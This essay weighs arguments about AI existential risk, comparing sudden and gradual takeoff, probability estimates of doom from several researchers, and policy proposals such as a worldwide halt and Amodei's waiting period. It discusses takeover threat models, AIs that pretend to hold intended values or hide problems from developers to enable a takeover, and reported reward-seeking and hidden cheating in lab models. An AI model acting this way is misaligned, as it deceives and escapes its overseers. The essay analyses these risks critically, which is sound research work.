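In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject both the stories of sudden takeoff and the idea that people must lose control. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people and organizations can keep controlling. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. In slides about the essay, Narayanan separates inventing a method from turning it into useful products and from getting people to adopt them. He sees a big gap between models and products, so rapid progress in the laboratory needn't bring equally rapid change elsewhere.

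If they are right, institutions will have time to notice problems and adapt, which makes most of the gradual routes to disaster less likely. But slow adoption doesn't guarantee that people will remain necessary. Kulveit and colleagues could accept that AI will spread as slowly as electricity did and still expect it to replace people in a way that electricity couldn't.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also covers a limited period. In the version the Knight First Amendment Institute published, they describe what they consider the median outcome and give no probabilities. Because they reject a fast takeoff, they see no need to imagine a world further ahead. That is reasonable for their purpose, but Arnold's problem arises in that later world. Their case is stronger against the scenario reading than against a slow loss of control that begins after the period they cover.

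The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their theses, including slow adoption, firm limits on the speed of progress, and the claim that controlling AIs is enough without aligning them. Both sides can cite the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, since OpenAI's controls failed but the damage was limited and people could investigate it afterwards. Neither fact is strong evidence about gradual disempowerment, which can happen without any break-in.

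### Which scenarios do researchers find likely?

Researchers who study these risks disagreed considerably about which scenario is most likely in a survey that Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published in 2021. They sent it to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then to say how likely it was that various scenarios were the cause. These included a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, both of Christiano's problems, war and misuse. Most respondents were also very uncertain about their own answers.

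Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 estimate by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who saw a 50 percent chance that people would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to human extinction. He placed 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040.

The survey is better evidence about the field than one person's estimate, but it is old. Its respondents answered before Kasirzadeh had described accumulative risk or Kulveit and colleagues had written about gradual disempowerment, so its questions couldn't name either. It also didn't measure how likely a catastrophe was, because respondents had to assume that one had happened.

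## How confident can each reading be?

The difficulty reading can justify a higher probability of doom than the scenario reading, because it counts disasters from both gradual and sudden takeoffs. But neither reading easily supports near-certainty of doom. The scenario reading would require a sudden takeoff to be nearly certain, while the difficulty reading would require alignment to be almost as likely to fail in a gradual takeoff as in a sudden one.

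Adding a detail to a story can't make it more probable, though it often makes it more convincing. *A and B* can happen only if *A* happens, so P(*A* and *B*) is never greater than P(*A*). People often break this rule. Yudkowsky's *Burdensome Details* describes an experiment in which 68 percent of subjects thought President Reagan was more likely to support unwed mothers and also make a particular cut than to support unwed mothers.

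Suppose a prediction of doom includes a short takeoff, an AI that improves itself, a single dominant AI and a secret plague. If each has an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance that all four happen is about 41 percent. This is a reason to doubt that particular story, but not to doubt doom in general, which could happen in other ways.

In the comments under MIRI's *The Problem*, Shlegeris compared the essay's picture of rapid progress to a warning about an invasion. Someone who fears an invasion of the United States but doesn't know which coast it will reach shouldn't announce an invasion of the East Coast. A larger army may be the remedy in either case, but listeners can't properly assess a claim that leaves out half of what the speaker expects.

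The difficulty reading doesn't depend on predicting how fast takeoff will be. But "doom will follow whatever the speed" is a stronger claim than "doom will follow if takeoff is sudden", because it also has to be true of gradual takeoffs.

### Losing to a chess engine

Anyone can predict that Stockfish will beat a human, even without being able to predict its moves. MIRI thinks we can likewise predict that a misaligned superintelligence would defeat humanity without knowing how. It quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who asks people to imagine the world as a larger chessboard on which machines make better moves. On this view, any detailed account of the takeover that critics demand is less likely to be right than the general prediction that the superintelligence would win.

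The inference works in chess because the engine and the human play for opposite results, start with equal pieces and follow fixed rules. Engines have also beaten people in many earlier games. Without the equal start, the inference can fail. If Stockfish had only its king and pawns, a decent amateur with a full set of pieces would win, even though Stockfish would still calculate further ahead.

People would start a conflict with AI with most of the resources. MIRI argues that skill matters even more in the real world than in a game such as chess, because the real world offers far more possible moves. It suggests picturing a superintelligence as, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as humans and so do almost two centuries of thinking every week. MIRI acknowledges that experiments would slow them down.

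MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) adds that an AI could quickly outperform people in science through any of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability. Because any one of these could be enough, the premise is more probable than any single route to it.

Such an AI could probably overcome a large initial disadvantage. But early in a gradual takeoff, an AI might be only slightly better than its opponents, who would have other AIs helping them. The chess analogy is therefore most convincing when one side is much stronger, and a sudden takeoff is one way for that to happen before anyone has prepared.

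The analogy also assumes that AI and people will be in conflict. MIRI argues for this separately, saying that most goals an AI might have would be bad for people. Not knowing the AI's goals therefore doesn't make the chance of a good outcome 50 percent, just as a lottery player doesn't have a 50 percent chance of winning because there are two possible results. This argument would be decisive if training picked goals at random.

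Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that AI training aims at a particular result. An image model trained on photographs almost never leaves the nose off a face, though a child drawing from memory might. If AIs learn human values as accurately as they learn faces, it doesn't matter that most other goals would be terrible. The important exception, Grace notes, is that training might produce an AI that only pretends to have the intended values, in which case its real values could be almost anything.

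### What has to go wrong?

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, highly capable AIs that make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
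| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Versions that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some AIs in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

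In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. He had never put much weight on the exact number. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood.

AI progress since 2021 has made the first premise much more likely. But even if the first two premises are certain, Carlsmith's original probabilities for the other four multiply to only about 10 percent. Most of the gap between his original estimate and Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty therefore comes from disagreement about how hard alignment is and whether people could contain a failure.

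None of the six premises is about speed, and Carlsmith doesn't consider a sudden takeoff essential to the argument, but speed still affects his figures. He expected a good number of warning shots before any trillion-dollar disaster, and he doubted that such a disaster would necessarily grow into full disempowerment, especially in a slower takeoff. If a sudden takeoff raised the fourth and fifth probabilities to 90 percent each, the product of all six would be 16 percent, about three times his estimate.

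### What has to go right?

*AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (Soares, 2022) puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90 percent. To people who had asked how he could be so sure that humanity would hit the narrow target of catastrophe, Soares answered that survival is the narrow target.

He says survival requires, among other things, a workable plan for using advanced AI to protect the world and an organization with enough time to carry it out. Researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. Their managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and nobody can leak the technology to less careful groups.

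Carlsmith's and Soares's framings can lead to opposite forecasts from equally modest probabilities. If doom requires six things to go wrong, each with an 80 percent chance, its probability is 26 percent. If survival requires six things to go right, each with an 80 percent chance, the probability of doom is 74 percent.

Soares's conditions are also correlated, as he acknowledges, because a world competent enough to meet one of them can probably meet others. This can matter a great deal. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that humanity is competent and meets each of ten conditions with a probability of 95 percent. Otherwise, it meets each with a probability of 50 percent. On average, each condition has a 59 percent chance, and multiplying ten of those gives a survival probability of 0.5 percent. The correct answer is

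0.2 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.8 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 12 percent.

Soares remains pessimistic because he thinks humanity has shown little competence. He cites the US government's response to COVID, which included banning private tests. He also notes that the conditions aren't all strictly necessary, since a good enough technical solution, for example, might make good management less important.

One commenter objected that Soares's model doesn't even include the premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Bensinger replied that human intelligence is far from the limit, since the average person can't multiply two eight-digit numbers mentally in under a second. That is a reason to expect AIs to surpass people, but it doesn't show that the first ones to rebel would win.

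Another commenter complained that the model leaves out the possibility of a very slow takeoff. The omission is serious because several of Soares's conditions concern time. He says a larger technical lead might give a careful group three years to work on alignment instead of six months. A slow takeoff could make many of his conditions easier to meet at the same time.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

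Yudkowsky thinks estimates like Carlsmith's tend to be too low. During the 2016 Republican primaries, he described what he calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*. His main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who had listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50 percent chance at each stage and a 2 percent chance overall. By the time Trump had passed four stages, Silver's method implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74 percent.

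According to Yudkowsky, people who estimate an outcome's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its stages make three mistakes. They don't revise their picture of the world enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. And they avoid assigning very high probabilities to stages, so they can make anything look unlikely by adding more of them.

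Multiplying conditional probabilities is still mathematically correct. Jeff Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics would work, and Yudkowsky called his estimate an egregious example. Kaufman replied that he *had* made each step conditional on the earlier ones. He had left out other routes because he thought one was far more likely than the rest. A commenter recalled that top forecasters in a prediction tournament used the method all the time. Carlsmith tried to check for the problem by reducing his argument to three premises. He again got about 5 percent, though he admitted he was used to thinking in terms of six premises.

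The same dispute arose over a blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog, who estimated the risk of extinction or disempowerment from misaligned AI at 2.6 percent. The estimate assumes a 90 percent chance that people build AIs that could decide to seize power. It then gives humanity four ways to escape:

- a 70 percent chance that ordinary training aligns the AIs
- if not, a 70 percent chance that better methods do
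- if not, a 60 percent chance that people see a near miss and shut the AIs down
- if not, a 20 percent chance that the AIs can't defeat humanity anyway.

The calculation is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6 percent. The blogger denied committing the fallacy because each figure assumes that the earlier escapes have failed. Harms replied that saying so isn't enough, and that the list leaves out misuse and gradual disempowerment. (The blogger had given misuse a separate 8 percent.)

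Harms is right that these failures should change what we expect next. If ordinary training hasn't aligned the AIs, alignment is probably harder than people thought, and better methods are more likely to fail too. If the second and third escapes each have only a 40 percent chance, the total rises to 7.8 percent, which is three times as high but still far from certainty. The third escape also depends on speed, because it requires an AI to act before it can win.

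The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four "survival stories", or ways humanity might survive. AI might never become powerful enough to destroy humanity, people might ban it, alignment might succeed, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous AIs. Doom requires all four to fail. If each had a 50 percent chance of coming true given that the others had failed, the probability of doom would be about 6 percent. If each had a 10 percent chance, it would be 66 percent.

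The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that this method gives only an upper limit, because there may be other ways to survive, such as aligned AIs restraining misaligned ones. Cappelen and colleagues accepted this in principle and were happy to add a fifth story. But they compared their method to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party by listing the likely reasons for missing it, and said it would be surprising if the friend missed it for a reason not on the list.

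That comparison makes the method look more reliable than it is. People know why friends miss parties because they have seen it happen many times, but nobody has seen a civilization survive superintelligence. Carlsmith's method has the reverse problem. It gives a lower limit, as he says, because catastrophe could happen without all six premises. If the individual probabilities were right, the true probability would lie between the two kinds of estimate.

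### How deadly must a gradual takeoff be?

A simple mixture shows how much a forecast depends on speed. Suppose that somebody does build a superintelligence. Let *s* be the probability that takeoff is sudden, *d*ₛ the probability of doom if it is, and *d*₉ the probability of doom if it is gradual. Then

P(doom) = *s* × *d*ₛ + (1 − *s*) × *d*₉.

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of a sudden takeoff, and a 90 percent chance of doom if it happens. If a gradual takeoff is equally deadly, the total risk is 90 percent, and the speed makes no difference. If the risk in a gradual takeoff is 30 percent, the total is 48 percent, with 27 points from a sudden takeoff and 21 from a gradual one.

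Someone who accepts the second set of figures should be extremely worried, but can't be nearly certain. Even if the chance of doom is 99 percent in the sudden case, it must be about 93 percent in the gradual case for the overall chance to reach 95 percent. The table gives the chance required in the gradual case for other values of *s*.

| Chance of a sudden takeoff | Risk in a gradual takeoff needed for 95% overall |
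|---|---|
| 10% | 95% |
| 30% | 93% |
| 50% | 91% |
| 70% | 86% |
| 90% | 59% |

Someone who thinks a gradual takeoff has about a 50 percent chance of ending in doom can be nearly certain of doom overall only if they are about 90 percent sure that takeoff will be sudden. The evidence on takeoff doesn't support that much confidence, so Yudkowsky and Soares need a strong argument that gradual takeoffs are almost always fatal.

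Yudkowsky sketched a scenario in the comments under *The Problem*. Suppose 24 things change between AIs whose failures people can observe and AIs whose failures kill the observers. Researchers see early signs of 12 of these changes and imagine another 6. That leaves 6 that nobody anticipated. Yudkowsky doubted that even two-thirds of the solutions people had found would work on the stronger AIs, and said two-thirds wouldn't be enough.

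This argument can produce a very high risk from fairly generous figures. If each of 18 solutions has a 95 percent chance of working, and each of 6 surprises has an 80 percent chance of being harmless, the chance that nothing goes wrong is about 10 percent. But this calculation assumes that any one failure is fatal and that failures are independent. If only 4 of the solutions and 1 of the surprises could be fatal if they went wrong, the chance of avoiding disaster is about 65 percent.

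Shlegeris replied that a pessimist has to explain why a particular difference between the two situations would make a safety method fail. Pointing out that they differ isn't enough, he argued, because a machine built in America usually works in Australia. He agreed that one difference is frightening: an AI working against its developers may hide a problem precisely because revealing it would prevent a takeover.

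Takeoffs also don't divide neatly into sudden and gradual ones. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* estimates the gap between human-level AI and an AI that could, with its own labs and factories, produce a century of technological progress in a year. It gives a 25 percent chance that the gap is under two years, 50 percent that it is under ten and 75 percent that it is under fifty. If the risk of doom in the four resulting ranges, from shortest to longest, were 90, 60, 40 and 20 percent (invented figures), the overall risk would be about 53 percent.

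### What drives people's estimates?

Personal estimates of the chance of doom, often called "p(doom)", reached a much wider public in September 2026. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people were alarmed to learn that AI researchers routinely discuss odds of 10 or 20 percent, and sometimes far higher. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) noted that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

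The estimates also don't all describe the same event.

| Who | Estimate | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Bentham's Bulldog | 2.6% | Misaligned AI kills or disempowers humanity at any future date |
| MacAskill | 1–10% | Existential catastrophe from AI, depending on the definition |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | Over 10% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 |
| Shlegeris | About 35% | AI takeover |
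| Soares | Over 90% | Ruin from misaligned AI within our lifetimes |

MacAskill's estimate depends partly on how fast he expects takeoff to be. He expects a relatively mild intelligence explosion, and thinks this might explain much of why he is more optimistic than some other researchers who take the risk seriously. He also expects many separate measures to each reduce the risk a little. But he considers the question of speed very much open and says he could change his mind completely.

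Speed matters even more explicitly to Shlegeris. A defender of *The Problem* asked whether a three-year period with AIs of nearly human ability would change the essay's conclusion. Shlegeris answered that it would make takeover look about three times less likely. If there were a 70 percent chance of such a period, his overall estimate of 35 percent would correspond to a risk of about 22 percent with it and 66 percent without it. (The 70 percent is invented.)

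One contributor to the essay replied that nobody can forecast those three years with much confidence, and thought that the hopes for using them well would tend to fail together. That is a good reason not to add up many small chances of success as if they were independent. But if the period is so hard to forecast, it is hard to be nearly certain that people would waste it.

Liam Robins's estimate shows how much the choice of method can matter. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026), he multiplied his probabilities for the claims in the argument and got 42.22 percent. He then gave 60 percent of the weight to superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, whose median estimate for 2050 was 0.88 percent:

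0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 42.22 ≈ 17.42 percent.

Robins's estimate would have been about 9 percent if he had given the superforecasters 80 percent of the weight, and about 30 percent if he had given them 30 percent. He reduced their weight from the 80 percent he had used a year earlier partly because they had badly underestimated AI progress. For example, they had given a 2.3 percent chance to an AI achievement in mathematics that happened in July 2025. The superforecasters were also estimating a somewhat different event, in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, so a takeover that killed few people wouldn't count.

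A year earlier, Robins had put the risk at 3.38 percent. The figure he calculated from the argument itself had since risen by less than 5 points, from 37.5 percent, so most of the increase in his estimate came from changing how he adjusted that figure.

He also became more optimistic about stopping a misaligned AI, because the incidents of 2026 had convinced him that danger would emerge gradually. He wrote that they had disproved the idea of a jump from harmless AI to AI capable of causing extinction. The incidents show that AIs can cause serious harm well before they can take over, but a later jump is still possible.

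*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that a takeover is plausible but argues that Yudkowsky's case doesn't justify a probability above 98 percent. People who agree on that can still disagree about whether the risk is 5 or 50 percent, and no available calculation settles it.

### Could anything refute the difficulty reading?

A prediction that AI will look safe until it kills everyone is hard to test. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who work at the AI company Mechanize, make this complaint about the pessimistic case in the title of their essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They also say Yudkowsky and Soares's book lacks the evidence its title leads readers to expect.

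An untestable prediction can still be true. Someone who sees a fuse burning toward a bomb may correctly predict an explosion, even though nothing unusual happens to the bomb beforehand. But that prediction is supported by independent evidence about how fuses and bombs work, and a high probability of doom needs similar support.

A person who treats evidence fairly must also count the absence of an event against a theory if the event would have counted for it. Suppose someone gives the difficulty reading a 60 percent chance, and thinks a serious incident in a given year is 90 percent likely if the reading is true and 60 percent likely if it is false. An incident should raise their confidence in the reading to 69 percent, and a year without one should lower it to 27 percent. A pessimist who cites the break-in at Hugging Face as confirmation therefore can't dismiss a long period of good behavior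 as irrelevant.

Good behavior may still be weak evidence of alignment, since a patient, misaligned AI would behave well too. Stronger evidence would come from situations where aligned and misaligned AIs should behave differently, or from understanding how AIs develop their aims.

The table compares what different observations would imply.

| Observation | Scenario reading | Difficulty reading |
|---|---|---|
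| AIs do nearly all AI research for years without progress accelerating | Strongly against | Little effect, except that people get more time |
| Rival companies stay close together all the way to superintelligence | Against a single dominant AI | Little effect |
| One generation of AI jumps far ahead on many measures | For | Slightly for, because people have less time to prepare |
| Training methods fixed in advance keep working on much stronger AIs | Little effect | Against |
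| Researchers correctly predict an AI's aims from its training and confirm them by inspecting the AI | Little effect on speed | Strongly against |
| Corrections repeatedly hide bad behavior without removing its cause | Little effect | For |
| AIs that could clearly take over leave people in control for decades | Against | Strongly against |

The difficulty reading therefore predicts that developers will keep finding unintended aims, that fixes will often fail in new situations, and that the problem won't disappear as AIs become more capable. The scenario reading makes more specific predictions about timing, which are easier to check.

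Grace describes other things we might see if the basic case is wrong. If powerful AIs needn't pursue goals relentlessly, many might plan business strategy or help win elections without ever trying to gain control of everything. If small errors in an AI's values are harmless, people who heard a superintelligence's intentions might be unable to guess whether they were an AI's or a human's. Grace also imagined in 2022 that people might mostly want AIs that turn inputs into outputs without trying to achieve anything in the world. The spread of AI agents since then has made that possibility less reassuring.

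At least one of MIRI's general claims has already failed as worded. MIRI wrote that as soon as AI can do something at all, or very soon afterwards, it does that thing vastly better than any human. A critic named chess, Go, essay writing and several other counterexamples. A defender of the essay agreed that the wording was exaggerated, since chess programs took about forty years to go from roughly human to seriously superhuman play, and Go programs took about eight. The defender still thought that AI often replaces people quickly once it is good enough for a task.

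That correction weakens an argument for a sudden takeoff, but provides little evidence about whether AIs will have the intended aims. The hardest part of the difficulty reading, what happens at the first critical try, also remains untested. Pessimists can reasonably say that good results in safer conditions don't guarantee success. But without evidence from that first try, it's also hard to justify 99 percent confidence that success is impossible.

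## What does each reading imply for policy and research?

People who expect a sudden takeoff should want safety measures ready before it begins, while those who expect alignment to stay hard even with more time should want any delay to be very long. Either belief can be true without the other, so a policy that makes sense under one combination of the two may be nearly useless under another.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much the combinations differ. Suppose a sudden takeoff lasts six months and a gradual one lasts ten years. Suppose also that the necessary research takes up to five years if alignment can be solved given time, and up to fifty if alignment is hard, with every length in each range equally likely. The table shows the chance that researchers finish before takeoff ends.

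| Takeoff | Alignment | No delay | 4-month delay | 2-year delay | 20-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Yields to time | 10% | 17% | 50% | 100% |
| Sudden | Hard | 1% | 2% | 5% | 41% |
| Gradual | Yields to time | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gradual | Hard | 20% | 21% | 24% | 60% |

This leaves out any research finished before takeoff. It also assumes that everyone obeys the delay, that research continues at its usual pace during it, and that companies use the results. The last assumption makes the row of 100s too optimistic, since a company can ignore a solution that already exists.

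### The four combinations

If takeoff is sudden and alignment is hard, a pause has to start before takeoff and last for decades. Testing between generations of AI achieves little, because there may be only a few generations and developers can't repair what the tests find. Experiments on present AIs are useful mainly as evidence to persuade governments to stop AI development. An accident could persuade them too, but they would have to notice it, agree on the cause and act within weeks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

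A sudden takeoff is less hopeless if alignment can be solved with enough time, because time is then the main thing missing. Even a one- or two-year pause could decide the outcome, if someone can impose it at short notice. Compulsory testing between generations of AI systems would also add time during the most dangerous months. Researchers should run as many experiments as they can before takeoff, since they will have little time for them once it starts. Small early accidents would be very useful in this case because the fixes would probably work, but nobody can count on a large accident happening in time.

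Suppose instead that takeoff is gradual but alignment stays hard. People would get plenty of warnings, and tests would keep finding failures, but developers might patch each one and carry on. Tests would help mainly if failing one forced a company to stop, and experiments would help by showing that current methods aren't working. A pause would still have to be long, but accidents might build support for it. Governments could reasonably wait for more evidence if they decided beforehand what evidence would make them act.

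If takeoff is gradual and alignment can be solved given enough time, most of the safety work is ordinary engineering. Developers test each generation, study its failures and correct them before building the next, and an accident is a reason to fix something rather than to stop altogether. A long pause would have large downsides and add little. MacAskill thinks a badly designed one could even do harm, because laggards would catch up while the leaders paused, and more companies would be racing when development resumed.

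### A worldwide halt

The halt that Yudkowsky and Soares propose suits both combinations in which alignment is hard. Collier reports that they would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024 without international monitoring. The largest training runs use tens of thousands. Yudkowsky and Soares would also outlaw research that makes AI more capable and, as a last resort, have governments destroy data centers that broke the rules.

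A limit as low as eight chips makes more sense for a long halt than for a short one. Suppose a dangerous AI takes 20,000 chips to train today, and better methods cut that number by two-thirds every year. After a little over seven years, eight chips would be enough. A lasting halt therefore needs a very low limit on chips, a ban on research into better methods, or both.

Supporters of the halt must assume that people wouldn't learn enough in the few extra years that milder measures might provide. If they hope to build superintelligence eventually, they must also assume that people can learn enough without building stronger AIs in the meantime. The second assumption was hard to believe a few years ago. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei says that slowing down in 2023 to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.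 He thinks researchers can learn an enormous amount from current models. He doesn't want a halt, but his view makes a halt in 2026 look more productive than one in 2023 would have been.

The usual objection to a halt is that it won't happen. Anthropic has said that a meaningful slowdown or pause would need the agreement of several well-funded labs in several countries, according to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa gave a slowdown "zero chance" and said that Elon Musk would never slow down, let alone China. This is a serious problem for the halt, but it doesn't affect whether anything less would be enough.

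Some people who don't share MIRI's near-certainty now want to stop as well. Christiano, long the leading gradualist, said in November 2026 that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. Someone who expects smooth progress can still want a pause if they think progress is about to become very fast.

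Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project also wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If China refused and was determined to race, he would have the companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the United States probably can't do it alone.

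### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei wrote his September essay because he had become convinced that AI was speeding up its own development, and because of the break-in at Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He believed that an extra year or two before models reached critical capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to advance alignment.

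At the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI may improve AI, and government powers to pace development. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he thinks people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they couldn't.

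The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. During the wait, a company couldn't use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Amodei calls this a "control rod", but it would work more like the delayed neutrons in Fermi's reactor, because it would add a lag to the loop of AI improving AI.

The lag adds less time than one might expect. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to estimate that a 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted voluntarily as an experiment, would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the last approved model, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

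Lifland similarly estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These figures are medians of very wide ranges, and they come from the same group's model, so they don't independently confirm Gould and Bostock's result.

A delay of 126 days is about four months, so Amodei must assume either that researchers will learn enough in that time or that the agency, once it exists, will make the delay much longer. In the table, the first assumption works only if takeoff is sudden and alignment can be solved given enough time. Even then, a four-month delay raises the chance of success only from 10 to 17 percent.

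The statistician Olle Häggström thinks the plan is hopelessly weak. He had compared AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei's September essay sounded to him like a proposal to slow down to 50, when the only sensible thing was to stop. After reading the second essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have said 85 instead of 50. Slowing down in fog does make sense if the driver can then see far enough ahead to brake, so whether the comparison counts against Amodei depends on whether tests can warn developers of danger in time for them to stop.

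A waiting period can also give people time for those tests. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company register each new version of a model with an auditor, then use it only for safety testing for a fixed period. The period might start at 10 days and rise to 90. It should probably get longer as models improve, because problems involving swarms of agents, long tasks or memory may take longer to appear. Training could continue during the wait, since stopping it would encourage companies to submit fewer versions for testing and would let ideas for improving AI pile up.

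A government could also limit the risk directly. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the example of requiring companies to keep the existential risk they incur below 1 percent per month, with independent assessors to enforce the limit. A company that stayed just under it could still cause about an 11 percent risk over a year and 30 percent over three years. More seriously, nobody knows how to measure such a risk to within one percentage point. The AI Futures Project considers this approach ideal in principle but acknowledges that it would need more preparation and might be hard to carry out well.

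Amodei would also keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, and he would let states pass stricter laws than the federal one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points, and both writers think liability isn't enough by itself. Companies can learn from lawsuits only after accidents that people survive, so liability helps most in a gradual takeoff.

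### The employees' letter

The people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 were more cautious. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The signers included senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

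Signers need to assume very little about how fast takeoff will be or how hard alignment is, only that people might one day want to slow down and couldn't do it without preparation. The preparation matters most in a sudden takeoff, when nobody would have time to work out how to check that a rival lab had stopped. But tools for slowing down cause no delay until somebody uses them, and the signers left open what would justify using them and what researchers should accomplish during the delay.

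Soares objected to this vagueness. He thought the letter was decent by the standards of 2024, but he asked what good "security measures" and "oversight" would do once a superintelligence was improving itself. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz agrees that the letter is as ambiguous as possible but thinks this was right, because it let people who disagree about the danger sign it. Soares's question is still a good one for anyone who thinks alignment is hard, because in that case a government that gains time only to improve security will be working on the wrong problem.

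### Everything and the kitchen sink

MacAskill favors what he calls an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, pursuing many technical and political measures at once, each of which would reduce the risk a little. These include ways of slowing an intelligence explosion, and he supports having governments monitor computing power. But in 2025 he leaned slightly toward thinking that faster progress at that time would be good, because an earlier explosion would have fewer chips to run on, so it would be slower, and society would take notice sooner. He thinks how the explosion happens matters much more than when.

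Small measures can add up. If the risk starts at 30 percent and each of ten measures removes a tenth of the remaining risk, it falls to about 10 percent. But the measures must work on different parts of the problem, or at least not fail together. If half of the original risk comes from something none of them affects, such as an AI that can pass every test, the total falls only to about 20 percent.

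One reader asked MacAskill how his small measures could produce a delay of several decades or an AI that doesn't kill everyone. MacAskill doesn't think such a long delay is necessary, but he has to assume that people will learn a lot during takeoff, with help from AIs of roughly human ability, and that what they learn will apply to the next generation of AIs. This is most plausible if takeoff is gradual and alignment can be solved with enough time, although several of his measures would be useful in any of the four combinations.

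The research organization RAND has recommended something similar for a different reason. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, RAND thinks so much about takeoff is unknown that the United States should spend money now to keep its options open, by investing in safety research, ways of verifying international agreements, and emergency plans. This is sensible for someone who can't tell which combination is true, as long as the options remain available until they can. A sudden takeoff might remove the option of stopping before then.

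### Who will do the safety work?

In 2022 Shlegeris argued that how people should work on AI safety depends on takeoff speed. In a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it did in 2022, so the people already worried about it do most of the alignment research and should try to solve the problem themselves. In a slow takeoff, weaker AIs show many of the same problems first, and companies have commercial reasons to fix them. A much larger number of ordinary researchers then do most of the work, and the people who worried early should look ahead for the parts that companies are likely to neglect.

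Events since then have mostly matched his description of a slow takeoff. Researchers at OpenAI and Google have measured reward-seeking and hidden cheating in their own companies' models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the break-in at Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause model training, as reported in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He also said companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to "harden". Anthropic now has outside evaluators working inside the company.

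Governments have done less. California and New York have passed laws that require AI companies to disclose more about safety. Amodei says a White House accord has encouraged companies to let in evaluators, and that the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. But *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

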